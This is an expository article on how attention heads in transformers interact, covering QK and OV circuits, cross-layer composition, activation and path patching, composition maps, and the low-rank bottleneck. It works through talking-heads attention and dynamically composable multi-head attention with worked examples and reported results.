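# How attention heads interact: excitation, inhibition and the sharing of attention patterns

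## What an attention head computes and where heads can affect one another

An attention head is one of several parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer, then uses the result to predict the next token. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give each token it can read, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to those weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design in a translation model with eight heads in each attention layer. GPT-2 small, an older language model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers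 of 12 heads.

Heads in the same layer compute in parallel, and in the standard design none uses another's output. Heads can still strengthen, weaken or substitute for one another, and some architectures deliberately connect them. The computation inside a single head shows where these interactions can occur.

### One head, step by step

The network keeps a running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each head adds its output to it, as does each MLP, the feed-forward network that follows the heads in a layer. Later layers read the sum. Most models also rescale the vector (layer normalisation), which the paper leaves out of its formulas for simplicity.

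Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which it uses as follows.

1. The head forms a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the position that reads, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each position it might read from. These vectors are short: 64 numbers each in the 2017 model, against 512 in the residual stream.
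2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. The result is the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$.
3. In a language model it sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that no position can read ahead.
4. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$. The weights for one query are positive and sum to 1.
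5. The head averages the values with these weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds the output $o_i = W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

The division in step 2 keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries its standard deviation is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size make the softmax's gradients tiny, which stalls learning.

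Suppose a query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first two tokens get less attention even though their scores did not change, because the weights must sum to 1. Changing one score therefore changes every weight in the row. The full table of weights, with one row for each query token, is the head's attention pattern.

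### Many heads, one sum

With $H$ heads, each has its own four matrices and its own result $r_i^h$. Vaswani and colleagues stack the results into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix:

$$\text{MultiHead}(x)_i = W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_i^H \end{bmatrix}$$

This looks as if the output matrix blends the heads. It does not, as Elhage and colleagues show by cutting $W_O$ into blocks of columns, one block for each head:

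$$\left[ W_O^1 \; \cdots \; W_O^H \right] \begin{bmatrix} r_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_i^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r_i^h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^h$$

If two heads produce the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix has columns $(1, 0)$ and $(2, -1)$, then stacking the numbers and multiplying by the matrix gives $(13, -5)$. Multiplying each number by its own column gives $(3, 0)$ and $(10, -5)$, which add up to the same vector. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones, but the sum is better for tracing what each head does.

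### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's matrices act in two pairs. The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and this QK circuit determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices act only through their product $W_O W_V$, and this OV circuit determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. Elhage and colleagues suggest separating the two with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns held fixed. In the simplified models they study, which have no MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the tokens because the first run has already determined where each head attends.

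A head can attend to the right token but write nothing useful from it, or write useful information but attend to the wrong tokens. Take the text "She put the apple back with the other", which could sensibly continue with "fruit". Suppose head A attends to "apple" with weight 0.8 but writes nothing that bears on "fruit". Head B has an OV circuit that turns "apple" into "fruit". At full attention, it would add 4 to the logit of "fruit" (the score the model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities). But B's QK circuit puts only 0.05 of its attention on "apple", so B adds only 0.2. With A's attention weight, it would add 3.2. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses the "apple" and "fruit" head as an illustration to motivate its architecture, and reports finding real heads with this mismatch in a preliminary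 study.

In a standard layer B has no way to use A's pattern. Head $h$'s score is

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h \, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

and the right-hand side contains the residual stream as it entered the layer, head $h$'s own matrices, and nothing else. Delete head A and B's scores stay exactly as they were, as do its weights and its output. Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Talking-Heads Attention*, describe the heads of a standard layer as performing "separate computations" that the layer sums at the end. The heads do read the same input, however, and two heads can come to attend alike for that reason alone.

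### Four routes from one head to another

**Mixing within the layer.** Heads can mix within a layer only in models with an added step that combines them before the layer has finished. Xiao and colleagues sort such designs by where the step goes. Some combine the heads' outputs, which takes little compute but leaves every attention pattern unchanged. Others combine the query, key and value projections, which takes more compute. Shazeer and colleagues placed the mixing between these two points, with one learned matrix just before the softmax, acting on the scores, and another just after it, acting on the weights. A composition map, the table of how much of each head goes into each mixed head, describes this last kind of mixing.

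In any transformer with two or more attention layers, an earlier head can affect a later one through **cross-layer composition**. The earlier head writes to the residual stream, which the later head reads, so the earlier output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Changing the queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while changing the values alters only the information it moves. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, depend on K-composition. Two given heads may not compose at all, because each works in a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and the earlier head can easily write to a part the later one does not read.

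**Addition of outputs.** Two heads in the same layer add their outputs to the same vector. If one writes a vector and the other writes its negative, the two cancel, even though each head computes what it would have computed alone. The MLP that follows can make the heads' effects non-additive. Suppose an MLP unit outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two heads. If each contributes 0.6, the unit outputs 0.2, but with either head missing it outputs 0, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) describes the MLP as what lets the heads in a layer interact.

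**Joint training.** Training adjusts all heads at once to reduce one shared prediction error, so a head that already supplies some piece of information lowers the gain from a second head supplying it too. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head attends to that token and does the same work. Michel and colleagues tracked how heads became unequal in importance as a small German-to-English translation model trained. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), translation quality fell in proportion to the share of heads they removed, regardless of how important their measure rated those heads. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original score. This is consistent with heads dividing the work between them, but the results would look much the same if some heads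 had never learned anything useful. Any effect one head had on another during training is fixed in the finished model's weights, so switching off the first head afterward does not undo it.

### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that two heads "work together" could mean that their attention patterns are similar, that one head changes what the other does, or that their contributions change the output in the same direction. These are separate claims that need separate measurements. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give an example of each in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences.

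Recording attention patterns on many texts and comparing them row by row is enough to show that they are similar. Wang and colleagues found three heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and position, that attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They named these Name Mover Heads. Two more, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but make the model less likely to output whichever name they attend to. Comparing patterns alone would put all five heads in one group. It also would not show whether one head influences another. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 have similar patterns but cannot affect each other's attention scores, because they are in the same layer. Negative heads do not attend like the other movers in every model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the larger GPT-2 medium has a negative head that attends to different tokens from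 the other movers, and whose attention depends on a mostly different set of earlier heads.

A causal claim requires an intervention. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average and measures what changes. Activation patching replaces the output with the same component's output on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching in most situations because the second input can isolate a single difference. For example, swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that handle the landmark, but not those that only register that the text is English.

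Patching the whole output of head A cannot show that A changes head B, because the altered output reaches every later component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a narrower test, in which the patch alters A's output only as an input to B. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ordinary patching cannot distinguish between A affecting the answer only through B and A affecting it directly while B reads A and boosts or dampens the result. Wang and colleagues ran the narrower test, which they call path patching, on four heads in layers 7 and 8. They replaced what these heads send to the Name Movers' queries with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. The Name Movers then gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So in the intact model, the four heads lower the Name Movers' attention to the wrong name, and Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition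 Heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. Their test lets the signal pass through MLPs, so it excludes other heads as intermediaries but not MLPs.

Head A may contribute to head B even if disrupting A leaves B unchanged. When B needs both A and a third head, disrupting A is enough to disturb B, but when either one suffices, disrupting A alone changes nothing. Michel and colleagues ablated each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. Only 8 of the removals changed the translation score significantly, and half of those raised it. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because each test left the other 95 heads in place.

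Logit attribution can be used to check whether two heads' effects on the output add up or cancel. It takes the dot product of a head's output with the vector that the model uses to score a given next token, which gives the head's direct contribution to that token's logit. The method works because the final residual stream is a sum, so the logits are also a sum of contributions, provided the last layer normalisation is treated as linear, as *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does. Probabilities do not add up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

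If one head adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1.5, together they add 0.5, whether or not either head affects the other. Heads 10.0 and 10.7 in GPT-2 small push the logit difference in opposite directions, but they are in the same layer, so neither can affect the other. Head 11.10 is in a later layer, so its output could depend on what the Name Movers wrote. Attribution gives both 10.7 and 11.10 a negative score, and only an intervention on the path between two heads can show whether one is affecting the other.

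## The composition map, a matrix that mixes attention patterns across heads

Each of a layer's $H$ heads has a table of attention scores before the softmax and a table of attention weights after it. Call head $g$'s table, of either kind, $A_g$. A mixing step replaces the heads' tables with weighted sums of them:

$$A'_h = \sum_{g=1}^{H} C_{hg} A_g$$

Xiao and colleagues call the $H \times H$ matrix $C$ the composition map. Its entry $C_{hg}$ is the weight of head $g$'s attention pattern in $A'_h$, the mixed pattern that head $h$ uses in place of $A_h$. Head $h$ keeps its own OV circuit. In a standard layer, $C$ is the identity matrix.

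The step handles each query-key pair separately. It turns the pair's $H$ numbers, one from each head, into $H$ new numbers, using the same matrix $C$ for every pair in the text.

### Reading the map

Xiao and colleagues name several arrangements of entries and draw them in separate maps for eight heads. A map for four heads has room for all of them:

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 1.0 & -0.3 \\ 0.6 & 0.7 & -0.3 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

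| Pattern | Where to look | In this map |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | the diagonal | head 2 scales its own table by 1.5, head 4 halves its own |
| Mutual excitation | two positive entries mirrored across the diagonal | $C_{12} = C_{21} = 0.2$ |
| Mutual inhibition | two negative entries mirrored across the diagonal | $C_{34} = C_{43} = -0.3$ |
| One-to-many sharing | a column with several large entries | column 1: head 1's table goes into heads 3 and 4 |
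| Many-to-one sharing | a row with several large entries | row 4: the tables of heads 1 and 2 go into head 4 |

Suppose the four heads give a token weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. After mixing, the weights are 0.52, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.31. Head 4 gave the token no weight before mixing, and 0.30 of its new weight comes from head 1.

The patterns can overlap. The 0.6 in row 4, column 1 is part of both head 1's one-to-many sharing and head 4's many-to-one sharing. Sharing can also go in only one direction, as when head 1 adds to head 3 but head 3 adds nothing to head 1, so their excitation is not mutual.

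Published maps differ in orientation. In the pseudocode of Shazeer and colleagues, the first index is the head a table comes from and the second is the head it goes to, so their matrix is $C$ transposed. A reader who takes it for $C$ will mistake one-to-many sharing for many-to-one sharing.

### Before or after the softmax

The same coefficients do different things to scores and to weights. If the layer mixes scores, the softmax turns their sum into a product. Within one row, $e^{s_{ij}^g}$ equals the weight $A_{ij}^g$ times a constant, so the weights after mixing are

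$$\text{softmax}_j\Big(\sum_g C_{hg}\, s_{ij}^g\Big) \;\propto\; \prod_g \big(A_{ij}^g\big)^{C_{hg}}$$

where $A_{ij}^g$ is the weight head $g$ would have given the token without mixing. If the layer mixes weights instead, the result is just $\sum_g C_{hg} A_{ij}^g$, with no softmax afterwards.

Take two heads whose weights for three tokens are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and mix them into one head:

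| Coefficients | Weights after mixing scores | Weights after mixing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.29, 0.43, 0.29 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 |

With both coefficients set to 1, mixing scores favours the middle token, which has a moderately high score in both heads but the top score in neither. This is because adding scores multiplies the heads' weights, up to normalisation, which acts roughly like "and". Mixing weights adds them instead, which acts roughly like "or", so it favours the two outer tokens, each of which has a high weight in one head.

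Mixing the scores before the softmax still gives positive weights that sum to 1. Mixing the weights after the softmax can make some of them negative, and each row then sums to $\sum_g C_{hg}$. For example, coefficients of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, and coefficients of 1 and −1 give 0. A head with a negative weight on a token subtracts that token's value from its output, which no standard head can do through its attention weights.

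Gating also has a different effect on scores than on weights. Doubling a head's scores squares its weights before they are rescaled to sum to 1, so the head attends more to the token that already had the largest weight. Doubling the weights themselves keeps their proportions the same and doubles the head's output.

In a language model, Xiao and colleagues mix the scores before applying the mask, because the mask sets later tokens' scores to minus infinity. If mixing came afterwards, a negative coefficient would turn those scores into plus infinity, and a coefficient of 0 would leave them undefined.

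### Mixing scores is the same as widening the queries and keys

With a fixed $C$, a layer that mixes scores computes exactly what a layer with wider heads and no mixing would compute. Xiao and colleagues prove this from the fact that a sum of dot products equals one dot product of longer vectors:

$$\sum_g C_{hg} \frac{q_i^g \cdot k_j^g}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \begin{bmatrix} C_{h1}\, q_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ C_{hH}\, q_i^H \end{bmatrix} \cdot \begin{bmatrix} k_j^1 \\ \vdots \\ k_j^H \end{bmatrix}$$

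Each $q_i^g$ is $W_Q^g x_i$, so one tall matrix produces the long query directly, and another produces the long key:

$$\tilde W_Q^h = \begin{bmatrix} C_{h1} W_Q^1 \\ \vdots \\ C_{hH} W_Q^H \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tilde W_K = \begin{bmatrix} W_K^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_K^H \end{bmatrix}$$

Mixed head $h$ is an ordinary head with these matrices, $H$ times as wide as before. With 12 heads and keys of 64 numbers, the new queries and keys have 768. All the mixed heads share one key matrix and differ only in the coefficients on their queries. The divisor has to stay at the square root of the original length, 64, for the two layers to match. (The published proof leaves the divisor out.)

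The two layers compute the same function but need very different numbers of parameters and multiplications. In a layer of that size, Shazeer and colleagues add 288 parameters to about 2.36 million with their two maps. They also tried a fully general layer, in which each head has unrestricted matrices in place of its QK and OV circuits. It needs about 14.2 million parameters and 4.5 times as many multiplications as the layer with the two maps.

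The equivalence also limits what "interaction" can mean. If $C$ is fixed, "head 1 adds to head 3's scores" and "head 3 has a wider QK circuit that includes head 1's" describe the same computation. The first description is more useful if the original heads do something recognisable on their own.

### Mixing weights is the same as rebuilding the value and output matrices

For weights, the proof starts from the layer's output at position $i$. Each head averages the residual stream with its mixed weights and passes the result through its own OV circuit, and the layer adds up the results. Swapping the order of the sums gives

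$$\sum_h W_O^h W_V^h \sum_j \Big( \sum_g C_{hg} A_{ij}^g \Big) x_j \;=\; \sum_g \Big( \sum_h C_{hg}\, W_O^h W_V^h \Big) \sum_j A_{ij}^g\, x_j$$

On the right-hand side, each head $g$ has its original attention pattern, but its OV circuit is now a weighted sum of all the heads' OV circuits, with coefficients from column $g$ of $C$. This sum is equivalent to stacking the layer's value matrices, scaled by $C_{1g}, \ldots, C_{Hg}$ respectively, and then applying the layer's whole output matrix. For example, mixing head 1's pattern into heads 3 and 4 has the same effect as using that pattern only in head 1 and having head 1 write what heads 3 and 4 would have written with it.

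Xiao and colleagues state this result with the map transposed. Their formula for the rebuilt head $g$ takes its coefficients from row $g$, and the last line of their proof then treats $\sum_g C_{gh} A_g$ as the mixed table $A'_h$, although they defined $A'_h$ with $C_{hg}$. A small case shows that the difference matters. Let the residual stream be a single number, let the OV circuits of two heads multiply by 3 and 5, and let the heads' original patterns give averages of 2 and 1. Head 1's pattern also goes into head 2:

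$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If we mix the patterns directly, head 1 writes $3 \times 2 = 6$ and head 2 writes $5 \times (2 + 1) = 15$, for a total of 21. If we rebuild the circuits from the columns, they multiply by 8 and 5, and the total is also $8 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 = 21$. If we use the rows instead, they multiply by 3 and 8, and the total is $3 \times 2 + 8 \times 1 = 14$.

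Swapping the indices corrects the theorem. The error doesn't affect a symmetric map, such as one with only gating and equal mutual excitation or inhibition, but it turns one kind of sharing into the other. Shazeer and colleagues had already folded their maps into the heads' matrices in 2020, and their version agrees with the column form.

### Maps that change from one pair of tokens to the next

Both proofs assume fixed coefficients. In the score proof, $C_{hg}$ moves into the query. If the coefficient were different for every query-key pair, the query at position $i$ would need a different value for each key, but a head computes only one query per position. Moving the coefficient into the key fails for the same reason. In the weight proof, $C_{hg}$ moves outside the sum over tokens, which is only possible if it is the same for every token.

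Xiao and colleagues conclude that combined projection matrices cannot reproduce such a map, and they count this as an advantage of mixing attention tables. Their own architecture, which computes its coefficients from the input, is more restricted than the general case because each coefficient is the sum of a part that depends on the query token and a part that depends on the key token. Longer queries and keys could therefore carry out both parts of the score mixing, but they would have to be nonlinear functions of the residual stream, which fixed projection matrices cannot compute.

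### The low-rank bottleneck

One reason to mix scores is that a single head can produce only a limited range of score tables. If its keys have length $d_k$, its score tables have rank at most $d_k$, however long the text. The rank of a table is the number of independent rows in it; every other row is a weighted sum of those.

The smallest case has heads of dimension 1. Take three tokens with residual streams $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Head 1 uses the first number as both query and key, and head 2 uses the second. Their score tables each have rank 1, and adding them gives a table of rank 2:

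$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the combined table, every token gives its highest score to itself. A head of dimension 1 can't do this for three tokens, because each of its scores is a product of two numbers, $q_i k_j$. Each query's highest score therefore goes to the largest or smallest key, never to one in between.

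In general, mixing can raise the rank to $H d_k$, which in the usual design is the full width of the residual stream. The gain depends on the heads having different keys. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) makes the same point about a language model's output layer, where mixing several sets of logits before the softmax does not raise the rank limit because all the sets use the same word vectors. By the same algebra, mixing scores adds no rank when all the heads in a transformer share one set of keys, as they often do to save memory.

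It is less clear how much the bottleneck hurts. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the head dimension is at least the number of tokens, and the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, the query and key matrices can be chosen to produce any pattern of positive attention weights. The proof uses the independence to set every score freely, then sets the scores to the logarithms of the desired weights. For smaller dimensions, the paper gives a counterexample with two tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0, so it always splits its attention evenly and cannot produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

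That counterexample is weaker than it seems because the failure comes from the input: a zero vector gives zero scores at any head size. The three-token example above isolates head size, since the tokens' vectors hold enough information and a single head of dimension 1 discards half of it. The positive half of the theorem is also limited, because it fits the matrices to one text, while a trained head must use the same matrices for every text.

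Bhojanapalli and colleagues raised the number of heads in BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, from 8 to 32 while keeping the parameter count the same, which cut the head dimension from 128 to 32. The F1 score on a question-answering test fell from 90.89 to 90.45. They then fixed the head dimension at 128 in a model with half the embedding size, and the score rose from 89.6 with 8 heads to 90.95 with 32. The parameter count also nearly doubled, from 168 to 319 million, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of rank. Comparing the 32-head model with a standard one of similar size is more informative. With 319 million parameters, it did about as well as the best standard model, which had 336 million.

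Shazeer and colleagues' unmixed models, which read 512 tokens at a time, kept improving as keys shrank from 128 numbers to 32 and got worse only at 16. Language modelling evidently does not need a head dimension close to the length of the text. One possible reason is that most attention patterns are sparse. In *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) proved that a head with fixed matrices can approximate any pattern with a bounded number of nonzero weights per row and column, given suitable inputs, and that the dimension it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The constants are large, though. For 1,000 tokens and a pattern with one nonzero weight per row, their formula gives a dimension of about 4,700 to keep every other weight below a tenth of that one. The result therefore shows how the required dimension grows,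 but it is not useful for judging what a head of size 64 can do.

Some tasks need high-rank attention heads. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, studied a layer that has to return whichever of several points on a sphere lies closest to a query point. One full-rank head can do this by scoring each point by its dot product with the query. With heads of rank $r$ in $d$ dimensions, the number of heads needed for a relative error of $\epsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$. Adding a second layer reduces this number for short inputs, but in practice extra layers don't always make up for small heads. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, trained six-layer transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and the models failed unless the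 head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

Mixing scores and mixing attention weights give different results on the nearest-point task. Suppose each of $H = d/r$ heads reads its own block of $r$ coordinates. The heads' scores add up to the full dot product, so a layer that mixes scores can give every head the correct pattern, and each head can then copy its own block of the answer. Fixed mixing of attention weights cannot solve the task with so few heads. It changes only the OV circuits and leaves every original QK circuit at rank $r$, and Amsel and colleagues' lower bound holds whatever OV circuits the heads have.

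Wider heads can also reduce the number of separate token-to-token relations a layer can store. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studied this capacity when the heads' key dimensions add up to a fixed total. When the relations outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, they interfere with one another, and many small heads store more of them than a few large ones, even if each token has only one correct target. The advantage disappears if the layer simply adds the heads' scores, because the sum is equivalent to one wide head. A composition map whose rows are all alike would also reduce the layer to a single attention pattern, so the benefit of mixing scores depends on the rows staying different enough to keep several distinct heads.

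## Fixed mixing and mixing computed from the input

Wider heads can do anything a fixed composition map can, so the case for a fixed map depends on whether it trains into a better model with the same resources. Shazeer and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a design called talking-heads attention. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues built a layer that computes a new map for every pair of tokens, which fixed projection matrices cannot imitate. Both groups report lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Both designs also slow training by more than expected from the added arithmetic.

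### Talking-heads attention, step by step

A standard attention layer has the same number of heads throughout. Shazeer and colleagues use three separate head counts, which can differ: $h_k$ sets of queries and keys, $h$ softmaxes, and $h_v$ sets of values and outputs. For one query-key pair, the layer works as follows.

1. The $h_k$ queries and keys give $h_k$ attention scores.
2. A learned $h \times h_k$ map turns these into $h$ mixed scores.
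3. Each of the $h$ mixed tables goes through its own softmax, which gives $h$ attention weights.
4. A second learned map, of size $h_v \times h$, turns these into $h_v$ mixed weights.
5. Each of the $h_v$ value heads averages its values with its own mixed weights, and the layer adds up the outputs as usual.

For example, with counts of 6, 24 and 6, the layer builds 24 attention patterns from six sets of queries and keys, then mixes them into six.

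The main tests used T5, a model with 12 encoder layers that process the input text and 12 decoder layers that generate the output. It learns by filling in missing stretches of text. The table gives log-perplexity (the natural logarithm of perplexity; lower is better) on held-out text after 524,288 training steps, and the seconds each step took. Keys and values get shorter as the number of heads grows, which keeps the parameter count almost constant.

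| Heads | Key length | Standard | Talking heads | Step time, standard | Step time, talking heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 1.695 | 1.659 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 64 | 1.678 | 1.641 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 32 | 1.669 | 1.624 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 48 | 16 | 1.682 | 1.603 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Mixing lowers perplexity by about 4% with 12 heads and 8% with 48. The standard layer gets worse between 24 and 48 heads, while the mixed layer keeps improving. Shazeer and colleagues suspect that keys of 16 numbers are too short to match well on their own, and mixing lets every softmax use the keys of all heads. They also tried mixing in BERT with 768 heads and keys of a single number each. That model scored 90.5 on question answering, compared with 88.5 for a standard model with 12 heads. They doubt that anyone would use such a model, because it needs so much computation.

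Each figure in the table comes from one full training run. Perplexity varied far less across four shorter runs of each configuration than between the two designs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The results on language tasks are less consistent. With 48 heads, accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 85.32% to 87.50%. With 12 heads, it went from 86.20% to 86.19%, although the paper claims an improvement on every quality metric at every head count.

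It is fairer to compare the mixed layer with a standard layer that takes the same time per step. Shazeer and colleagues trained a standard layer with 24 heads and 64-dimensional keys, which reached 1.625 at 0.22 seconds per step. Talking heads, with 24 heads and 32-dimensional keys, reached 1.624 in the same time per step. The standard layer had twice the attention parameters and did about 1.7 times as many multiplications, so mixing reduced both but did not shorten training on that hardware.

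### Which part of the mixing helps

The number of softmaxes matters most. With six heads of each kind, log-perplexity was 1.659. Raising only the number of softmaxes to 24 lowered it to 1.641, but keeping six softmaxes and raising the numbers of query-key heads and value heads to 24 gave 1.667. Extra queries, keys and values did not help until the layer also had more distinct attention patterns.

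With 24 heads, the standard layer scored 1.669. Mixing only the scores gave 1.652, mixing only the weights gave 1.636, and mixing both gave 1.624. The larger gain from mixing weights fits poorly with the low-rank argument for mixing scores, because a fixed map on the weights cannot raise the rank of any QK circuit. On MNLI, neither map helped alone, but using both added one percentage point.

The benefit of mixing also depended on the kind of attention layer. T5 has three kinds, and Shazeer and colleagues tried mixing heads in one kind at a time. Log-perplexity fell to 1.655 with mixing in the encoder and to 1.646 with mixing in the layers where the decoder attends to the encoder's output. Mixing made no difference (1.671) in the decoder's attention to its own text, the only kind a GPT-style model has. That result may not hold for decoder-only models, however, because T5's decoder generates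 only 114 tokens at a time and gets most of its information from the encoder.

### What the learned maps look like

Shazeer and colleagues plotted the maps of a 12-layer BERT with 12 heads. The maps were not sparse, and their diagonal entries were no larger than the rest. The researchers had expected this, because their layer does not pair each set of queries and keys with a particular set of values.

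The same freedom limits what anyone can learn from such a map. Swapping two of the softmax heads, along with their rows in the first map and their columns in the second, doesn't change what the layer computes, but it moves some entries off the diagonal of each map. Gating, mutual excitation and mutual inhibition all depend on where the diagonal is, so in talking-heads attention they partly depend on an arbitrary numbering. The swap doesn't affect sharing, because a column with several large entries still has them when its rows are reordered.

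They also report that no eigenvalue of these matrices is smaller than 0.001 and conclude that a much simpler matrix would not approximate them. That threshold is too low to support the conclusion, because if the large eigenvalues are near 1, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001 contributes almost nothing.

### A first attempt at input-dependent maps

In an appendix, Shazeer and colleagues make the maps depend on the text by adding linear functions of the query token's vector and the key token's vector. With 12 heads, log-perplexity fell from 1.641 to 1.595, but each training step took twice as long and the question-answering score dropped from 91.38 to 90.17. The pattern was the same with 24 heads, and MNLI accuracy also fell, from 87.42% to 85.94%. Using the input-dependent maps only in the encoder removed most of the harm, and the scores were 91.99 on question answering and 86.97% on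 MNLI.

The fine-tuned model therefore predicted held-out text better but was no better at these tasks. The design also needs many parameters, because a linear function produces every entry of an $H \times H$ map. With 32 heads and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each of the four input-dependent terms in a layer needs about 4.2 million parameters, or about 17 million per layer.

### The Compose function

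Xiao and colleagues make the map cheaper to compute by restricting its form. Their layer applies a function called Compose to the scores and then again, with separate parameters, to the weights. For query token $i$ and key token $j$, it multiplies the pair's $H$ numbers by the map

$$C^{(i,j)} = B + U_i D_i + \text{diag}(g_i) + \tilde U_j \tilde D_j + \text{diag}(\tilde g_j)$$

The five terms are the five branches of the function.

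- The base branch $B$ is an ordinary fixed map, the same for every pair.
- $D_i$ and $U_i$ form the query's low-rank branch. A small two-layer network computes both from the query token's vector. $D_i$ has size $R \times H$ and condenses the pair's $H$ numbers into $R$ numbers, and $U_i$ has size $H \times R$ and spreads those back over the heads.
- $g_i$ holds one gate for each head, a linear function of the query token's vector squeezed into the range from −1 to 1.
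- The terms with tildes do the same for the key token, with parameters of their own.

In the final design, Xiao and colleagues replace $B$ with the identity matrix, so each head starts from its own attention and the other branches adjust it. This gives the diagonal a definite meaning, which it doesn't have in talking-heads attention. Both groups found that training goes badly unless the input-dependent terms start small.

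They set $R$ to 2. Each row of $D_i$ picks a blend of heads to read from, and the matching column of $U_i$ sets how much of that blend each head receives. Suppose four heads give a token weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. If the row is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the column is $(0, 0, 0.6, 0.6)$, the branch reads 0.5 from head 1 and adds 0.3 to each of heads 3 and 4, so the new weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. This is one-to-many sharing, while a row of $(0.6, 0.7, 0, 0)$ with a column of $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ would be many-to-one sharing into head 4.

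Each row and column together make one sharing pattern. At rank 2, the query can supply two patterns and the key two more, so a pair of tokens can have at most four at a time, however many heads there are. The gates slightly extend what these patterns can express. For example, mutual excitation of 0.2 between heads 1 and 2 takes two patterns without the gates but only one with them. In that pattern, both heads give and both receive, and the gates subtract the 0.2 that each head has added to itself.

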